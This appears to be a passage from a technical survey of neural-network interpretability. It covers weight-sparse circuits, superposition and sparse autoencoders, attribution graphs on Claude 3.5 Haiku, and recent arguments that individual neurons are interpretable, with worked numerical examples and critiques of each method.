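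They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as many of the model's units as it could while keeping the error below a fixed limit, freezing each removed unit at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

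The circuit for closing a string has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron is active after either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark comes next. The model still does the task almost perfectly when the researchers freeze everything outside the circuit. When they ablate only the units in the circuits, performance falls sharply.

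A circuit for closing Python lists gave a better test. A simple list ends with one square bracket, while a list inside another list may need two. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head makes the model close two brackets when that average is high. The average doesn't show how many brackets there are, because one among five tokens and two among ten both give 0.2. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close two when it should close one.

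Both predictions were correct for the complete model, not just the extracted circuit. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence for any circuit, because the researchers used the description to find mistakes they had not seen before.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, fewer connections mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

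The method's value therefore depends largely on what we can learn about dense models from sparse ones. The failure on long lists suggests that the two sometimes work in similar ways, although different algorithms could share a weakness. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. They changed a sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model holds and uses corresponding information, but not that it does so through the same small circuit.

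*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers one at a time, but that this is not true of ordinary dense transformers.

The circuits may also be unfaithful to the sparse models themselves. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' "true computations". The removal algorithm looks for a small set of units that can do a task, but the complete model might do it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The correct predictions about brackets partly reduce this doubt for that circuit, but most of the 20 tasks had no such test.

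### Small circuits and large networks

The three main cases do well on different requirements for a map:

| Requirement | Curve detectors | Modular addition | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describable units | Yes, for one family and its main inputs | Yes, as circles and groups of neurons | Mostly, though some units also do other jobs |
| Manageable number | Yes, because one pattern repeats | Yes | Yes, for simple tasks |
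| Interactions included | The main ones, but not many small weights | Yes, though one step is in dispute | Yes, within each circuit |
| High coverage | No | Yes, but the network does only one thing | No |
| Correct predictions on new inputs | Yes, for artificial curves | Ablations went as expected, but the analysis had already used every input | Yes, for brackets |

Only the modular-addition network has both a manageable number of units and high coverage. People have understood most of it even though it has more than 200,000 parameters. But it does a single task with a short mathematical description, and a network that has to write code or recognise a thousand kinds of object may have no comparable summary.

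In the other two cases, the maps are small mainly because they leave out most of the network. The curve detectors are ten neurons in one early layer. Gao and colleagues closely studied three of their 20 tasks, choosing ones that looked simple. They spent about a day on each circuit but only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

Studying more circuits would raise coverage, but the coverage of each circuit can't simply be added up, because circuits can share units. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses only nine of them. The others presumably help with different tasks, so labels based on string closing may not fully describe what these components do in the model. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's units kept the same meaning across all the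 training data and others did not. Explaining a model through a collection of circuits would therefore also require explaining what happens when several circuits use the same units at once.

Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole network into statements about its circuits. Gao and colleagues are less sure. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, perhaps too large to study without automated help, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

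## Features extracted from activations

The deeper circuits of InceptionV1 were hard to read because single neurons there had several unrelated functions. A sparse autoencoder, used to get around such neurons, is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label the features instead of the neurons. The usual reason to expect this to work is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

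### Three features in two numbers

A layer with only two numbers can keep track of three features if each feature has its own direction. Suppose the features are Arabic text, computer code and DNA sequences, and their directions point evenly around a circle:

Arabic: (1, 0)
Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
DNA: (−0.5, −0.87)

A network stores a feature by multiplying the feature's direction by its strength and adding the result to a layer's activations. A later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the same direction and applying a ReLU.

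| Features present | Activations | Arabic read-out | Code read-out | DNA read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Code at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Arabic and code at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The read-out is perfect when one feature is present, because the totals for the other two are negative and the ReLU turns them into zero. When two features are present, each is read out at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every read-out is zero. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as Arabic and DNA.

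Neither of the two numbers has a simple meaning. The first goes up with Arabic and down with both code and DNA, so someone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a real neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is not the only possible cause of neurons with more than one meaning, and some researchers argued in 2026 that others had overstated it. Bricken and colleagues themselves give an example without any superposition. A single on/off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If it turns on only for A, the network can predict A with certainty but must give the other three equal probability, for an average error of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A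 and B, the network always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings.

### How the autoencoder finds the directions

In the example we chose the directions ourselves. A sparse autoencoder has to find them from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns the strengths back into a copy of the activations:

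f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
copy of x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm

Here d1 to dm are the directions of the m features in the dictionary, W is the encoder's weights, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = squared error of the copy + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fm)

The second part is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. It is needed because a dictionary with more features than neurons can produce the same activations in many ways, so an accurate copy alone does not identify the features. In the example above, strengths of 2, 2 and 1 give the same two numbers as strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The penalty is 5λ for the first list and 2λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses fewer features.

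The penalty also makes the copy less accurate. If Arabic is the only feature present, at strength 2, and the autoencoder gives it strength s, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest when s is 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the autoencoder would give Arabic a strength of 1.8. If Arabic were present at only 0.1, the autoencoder would give it a strength of 0. A higher λ produces shorter lists of active features but makes the autoencoder miss more of what was there. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

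Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful methods of finding sparse features, partly because those methods might recover features that the network cannot read. Their encoder is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, much like a layer of the network, so it should not be much better at separating features than the network is.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Rabiza answered Creel using a study by Bricken and colleagues, an early and detailed demonstration of the method on a language model. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

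One extracted feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic, and the one whose activity best matched the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. Someone who studied only neurons would probably have missed the feature.

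Bricken and colleagues chose this example because Arabic is easy to detect automatically. To find out whether typical features were as clear, one of them scored a sample of features and neurons for clarity without knowing which was which. The rater saw texts that activated each one weakly as well as strongly, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in the texts that activate them most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

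Claude, Anthropic's language model, also wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, a model had to judge from the description whether a feature would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Many descriptions were therefore still a poor guide to what the features do.

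The features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the user chooses. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The researchers could not explain the third at first, but then noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They call this division of one feature into several "feature splitting".

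Later dictionaries were much larger. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested some with up to a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a related method with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

### A longer map of a second network

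Features resolve only part of Creel's objection, because they are easier to describe than neurons but there are even more of them. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

The best argument for calling a feature dictionary transparent is that only a few features are active at once, so a person who wants to understand how the layer processes one sentence can ignore nearly all of the dictionary. Understanding how the layer processes sentences in general still requires learning thousands of features or finding a way to group them.

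A dictionary also describes the autoencoder, which only approximates the original layer. Bricken and colleagues measured the gap by replacing the layer's activations in the language model with the autoencoder's copy. The features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, so if removing the layer would raise the model's error by 1, using the copy raises it by 0.21.

For structural transparency, even a perfect dictionary is at most a list of parts, because it leaves out how features affect one another. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a system carries out, from representational interpretability, the study of what its internal states represent. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks work on sparse autoencoders belongs more to the second. He adds that a list of active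 concepts can be badly ambiguous. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

### Whether the features belong to the network

A list of features extracted by an autoencoder would still be useful if the features were parts of the network and not just of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether they are, but conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set.

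In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence that sparse autoencoders do not recover a complete set of indivisible features. They took features from a larger autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations and added them to a smaller one. Some of these features made the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations more accurate, because they carried information it had been missing. Others made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller autoencoder already held the same information in another form. To test whether features could be split further, they also trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

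The sparsity penalty helps explain such combinations. Suppose a network represents colours and shapes in separate, perpendicular directions. A small dictionary with three colours and three shapes would describe a blue square with two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can have a single feature for blue squares, which would need a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the larger one incurs a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder may learn nine coloured shapes even if the network has only six features. The larger dictionary would then represent the network's own features less accurately.

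Leask and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders may be useful, and advise trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task. This is sensible, since an engineer may want to describe an adder by its gates for one purpose and by its stages for another. But an adder's stages consist of its gates, whereas a blue-square feature might not correspond to any single thing in the network.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. If the method finds features that are already present in the activations, the seed should not matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)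 reports that autoencoders can perform well even when their features are not reproducible.

Bricken and colleagues had found better agreement when they trained a second transformer with a different seed and its own dictionary. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the second dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of the difference may come from the type of autoencoder, since Paulo and Belrose found that the older kind, with a penalty like the one above, was more stable than TopK.

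The strongest reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the chance that a feature similar to a given one would appear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. In an artificial test with known features, different runs could find the same plane in activation space but describe it with different pairs of directions. Claims about a stable feature, or about a whole group of unstable ones, are therefore safer than one would expect from the 30% figure, but a label on a single unstable feature may describe little more than the directions one run happened to find.

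Some features that look meaningful also appear in networks that have learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of their transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". A person could easily label these features, but the labels would describe the text rather than a learned algorithm.

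The remaining features of the shuffled network responded to apparently arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that the richer features of the trained network come from training. Their better argument is that the autoencoder is trained without information about how features affect the model's output. When ablating the Arabic feature harms predictions of Arabic, the text alone cannot explain the effect. Tests of such effects should therefore count for more than ratings based on which texts activate a feature.

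The unexplained 21% is partly due to the dictionary's size. With 131,072 features, it fell to 5.5%, but this took 256 features per neuron. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain in accuracy to need more new features than the last. They also warn against treating the recovered share as the share anyone understands, because some features are hard to interpret.

A feature can also have a good label but fail to respond when the label applies. A person who sees only texts that activate a feature for harmful requests will not notice the harmful requests that it misses. Tian and colleagues tested for such gaps by giving a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and asking for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts were fair tests, since people who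 compared them with the originals judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from texts that did, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

Those 82 features are only about 6% of the interpretable ones, and most features did well. However, Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the text was shortened. In the million-feature dictionary, this removed almost 80% of the sample, so the results provide little evidence about most of that dictionary. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

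One known cause of gaps in a feature's coverage is that a more specific feature can activate in its place, so that a feature for mathematics is inactive whenever a feature for algebra is active. The Arabic feature missed five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active on exactly those five. The autoencoder still represented the information, but anyone who relied on the first feature to detect Arabic would have missed those examples.

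Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders to see whether their features could serve as "atomic interpretable units". They set five criteria:

- Each feature stands for one concept.
- No two features stand for the same concept.
- The features cover all the concepts.
- Every feature is active on some inputs.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.

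Zhang and Wang were especially interested in dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation, because mislabeling one misrepresents more of that activation. They gave a language model a description of a feature and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest.

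The average gap of 2.3 percentage points is small. For two of the seven types of autoencoder, the dominant features scored slightly better and the difference was not statistically significant, though Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings for those two types were responsible. The gap was larger for some types, about six points in one case, but even that would hardly show that dominant features are uninterpretable.

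Their evidence of duplication is more troubling for a map. Dominant features typically appeared in 1.64 times as many near-duplicate pairs as the average feature. In one pair, the first feature responds to "the" and the second to possessives such as "whose". They are rarely active together, so a person reading examples would give them separate labels. But adding either feature to the model's activations changed later predictions in almost the same way. A feature's label can therefore be right about its inputs but misleading about its role. The map can still be useful, since someone who knows about the duplication can group the two features.

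### A replacement model for one prompt

Attribution graphs are meant to show the interactions that a dictionary leaves out. Anthropic researchers introduced them in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one, and the other paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An autoencoder copies a layer's activations, while a transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, so a transcoder can replace the layer's calculation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Putting this transcoder in place of all the model's neurons produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

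The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and reproduced the layers' outputs with an error of about 22%.

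To study a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model on it, record its attention patterns, and fix the replacement model's attention to the same patterns. At each token, they also add an error term to each replaced layer's output, equal to the difference between the original layer's output and the replacement's. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

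The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. An arrow's strength is its source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Nobody can interpret the error terms, which have arrows going out but none coming in.

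In one case, the researchers asked Haiku to write malicious software, garbling some of the words in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. The effect of stricter and looser pruning is easy to see in one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

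| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. The default setting kept 55 nodes. A person then groups nodes with similar roles and draws a simpler diagram of the groups. The diagram is small enough to read, but the transcoder, the pruning and the grouping each lose information.

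### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have produced this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas group and the capital group together make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

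The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They pushed each group of features below zero, which is a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely changed the group for naming capitals, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming capitals, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

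The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and identified the features that represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate step that represents the state.

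The evidence is weaker for the finer details. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiment's design guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in Haiku's answers. The feature labels are also rough. One "Texas" feature responds to text about law and government in Texas, a distinction that hardly matters for this prompt but could matter for another.

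The circuit does not seem to be unique to Haiku. *ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuitry that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model first recalls the state and then its capital. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, which has allowed other groups to try it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

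Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt, and that even on those prompts they had found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention is one reason for the failures. Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that features on the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how Haiku picked out 1945. The attention layers made that selection, and the method copies their attention patterns without explaining what produced them.

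Small mismatches also build up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and its corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged much further over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for long chains of effects.

### One run or the whole program

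An attribution graph is closest to what Creel calls run transparency, because it describes what happened when a model processed one prompt. Its activations, attention patterns and error terms are specific to that prompt, and a graph for another prompt may have different nodes and arrows. Unlike run transparency, an attribution graph would not reveal a hardware fault.

Creel's complaint that a trace links only one input with one output also applies to an attribution graph. But the graph is more informative than a bare trace because it groups small steps into larger ones that a person can name. The California experiment used groups from two prompts to predict how Haiku would answer after a change to its activations. To that extent, the graphs provide some structural knowledge of how Haiku handles state capitals.

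A structural account would need connections that hold for every prompt. The transcoder has fixed weights between its features, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights, but most are hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same activations, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them that never affects what the model does. The researchers can filter out such weights by checking which features are active at the same time, but this also hides cases in which one feature matters because it always switches another off.

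Feature splitting makes it even harder to generalise from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

The researchers' best global map covers the addition of two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could chart exactly when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, one set of features computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while another estimates the answer's rough size. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. The fixed weights show the same arrangement for other sums. For example, features for "6 +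 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers that end in 5.

Testing features on every possible input comes much closer to structural transparency, at least for the replacement model and one small task. It also gave the researchers a rare chance to check their labels, which showed that they had made many mistakes when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they had taken one feature to mean that the answer ends in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same check isn't possible for features involved in refusing a request, because nobody can list every possible input.

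## Studies that return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up too early on using a network's own neurons as the units of a map. If neurons are good enough units, autoencoders and transcoders are unnecessary. A map can then use the small units that Creel thought unhelpful and describe the network itself rather than an approximation of it.

### Gated neurons

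The language models in these studies have gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the neurons in the exclusive-or networks. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z.

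| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A positive gate lets the up value through, and a negative gate blocks almost all of it. The neuron then multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation adds the vector and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs may need separate descriptions. Some researchers treat them as the neuron's two "poles".

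### Circuits built from neurons

One reason to prefer autoencoder features was that circuits made of neurons seemed to need many more units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the usual comparison was biased against neuron circuits. Earlier studies had used the output of a whole layer, which sums the output vectors of all its neurons, so each number mixed contributions from thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

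Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Each sentence had a partner in which the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers used a scoring method called RelP:

1. Run the model on a sentence and measure how strongly it prefers the correct verb form.
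2. Hold certain nonlinear steps, including the attention patterns, at the values they had in that run. A change in a neuron's activation then has a proportional effect on the preference.
3. Multiply that effect by the difference in the neuron's activation between the two partner sentences.
4. Average the scores over 300 pairs and keep the neurons with the highest ones.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for "athlete" and −1 for "athletes", and each increase of 1 strengthens the preference for "does" by 0.1. The activations differ by 3, so the neuron's score for that pair is 3 × 0.1, or 0.3.

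The researchers tested each circuit on 40 new pairs, using the original model with nothing held fixed. Setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation should preserve the model's preference, and doing the same to those inside it should destroy the preference. A circuit needed about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons to pass both tests almost perfectly. Circuits of neurons were now about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

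This shows that few neurons matter for agreement, but not that anyone can explain what each one does. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to keep a little over 80% of the preference, far too many for a person to read.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined meaning by repeating the Dallas test that Anthropic researchers had run on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the answer "Austin" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written for an earlier project. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital, much like the groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing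 the strength of any group except the one for the word "state" changed the model's top answer.

A single neuron, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers varied its strength on 50 questions like the one about Dallas, and in most of them they could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the neuron has a consistent function in this task.

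But the readable diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose the other 23 partly because their descriptions made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also fixes the attention patterns when it assigns scores, so its circuits, like the attribution graphs for Haiku, do not show how the model determines which tokens to attend to.

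### Cars, cats and dogs

Small circuits do not explain why so many neurons seemed to have unrelated meanings. Cammarata proposed an answer in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He had helped write "Zoom In", which introduced many researchers to polysemantic neurons, and now thinks he and his coauthors misread its main examples.

In one circuit, InceptionV1 detects a car and then seems to spread this information over several neurons that detect dogs. The 2020 interpretation was that the network had stored the car in an unusual combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says this was the only such circuit the team ever showed, and the only one he ever saw. He also says that nothing in the network reads that combination. If so, the example is poor evidence for superposition, because storing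 a feature is useful only if a later layer can read it.

Another well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. This explanation is attractive because it replaces two descriptions with a single short one. But such explanations are easy to invent afterwards, since almost any two things have something in common. This one would be more convincing if drawings of plain V shapes activated the neuron, as drawings of plain curves activated the curve detectors.

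Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The history helps explain the combination, but it does not shorten the description much, because predicting when this neuron will be active still requires knowing about both the letters and the phrase. Cammarata's point is more useful for deciding where to look next. If meanings grow out of one another, a researcher who knows one of them can make a good guess at the others.

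His best evidence comes from changing InceptionV1's architecture. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. After he added existing techniques for helping deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, although the network's size and training data were the same. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the only reason the original was hard to interpret.

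Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300 and found all of them broadly legible. In a small network, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, one would expect more unrelated meanings per neuron in the small network. These results still depend on his judgement of what is easy to interpret, and they come from networks that sort photographs.

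For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B:

| What the neuron's pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they came from different models, tools and standards. Counting poles separately also affects the comparison. If a neuron activates positively on ships and negatively on tax law, each pole has one meaning, but an older study might have called the neuron polysemantic. Counting poles separately seems reasonable for gated neurons, whose poles have opposite effects on the residual stream.

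The 90% figure depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts. Strong activations of one neuron concern the Titanic, while weaker ones concern voyages in general, or steam engines and other technology of the time. Cammarata's tool also wrongly listed some texts as unrelated to the Titanic neuron, because it examined only the words before each activation and missed that the next word was "boat". He warns against relying on the exact number, and says he included it only because early readers felt lost without one.

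### Testing descriptions by prediction

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata wrote with colleagues at Goodfire, supplies more of the measurements that his essay lacked. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has its neurons divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

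They first tested whether weak activations matter, since these are the hardest to describe. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons active per layer. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

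Tigges and colleagues examined whether a neuron's strong activations have one purpose or many. A neuron might do the same thing in two texts about different subjects, so comparing the subjects could be misleading. They instead traced which earlier neurons caused an individual activation and which later neurons it affected, and called the result a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes", each of which should correspond to one function of the neuron.

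Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons had several important modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic. For a component map, grouping by subcircuit improves on a label because it describes a neuron's interactions as well as the texts that activate it.

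Any procedure that sorts examples into groups will produce groups, and a language model can usually name them, even if the groups are meaningless. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this danger to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods have similarly produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

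Tigges and colleagues include baselines that use random directions in a layer's activations. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so it still carries information about the text and may well respond to something a person can name. To show that neurons are good units, a study must find that they have clearly fewer modes and more readable descriptions than such mixtures. This baseline tests whether neurons are special within a trained network. A separate baseline, a network with random weights, tests whether the explanation depends on training.

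For their final test, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and then checked how well other models could use these:

- Given a description, a model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was a random piece of text.
- When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
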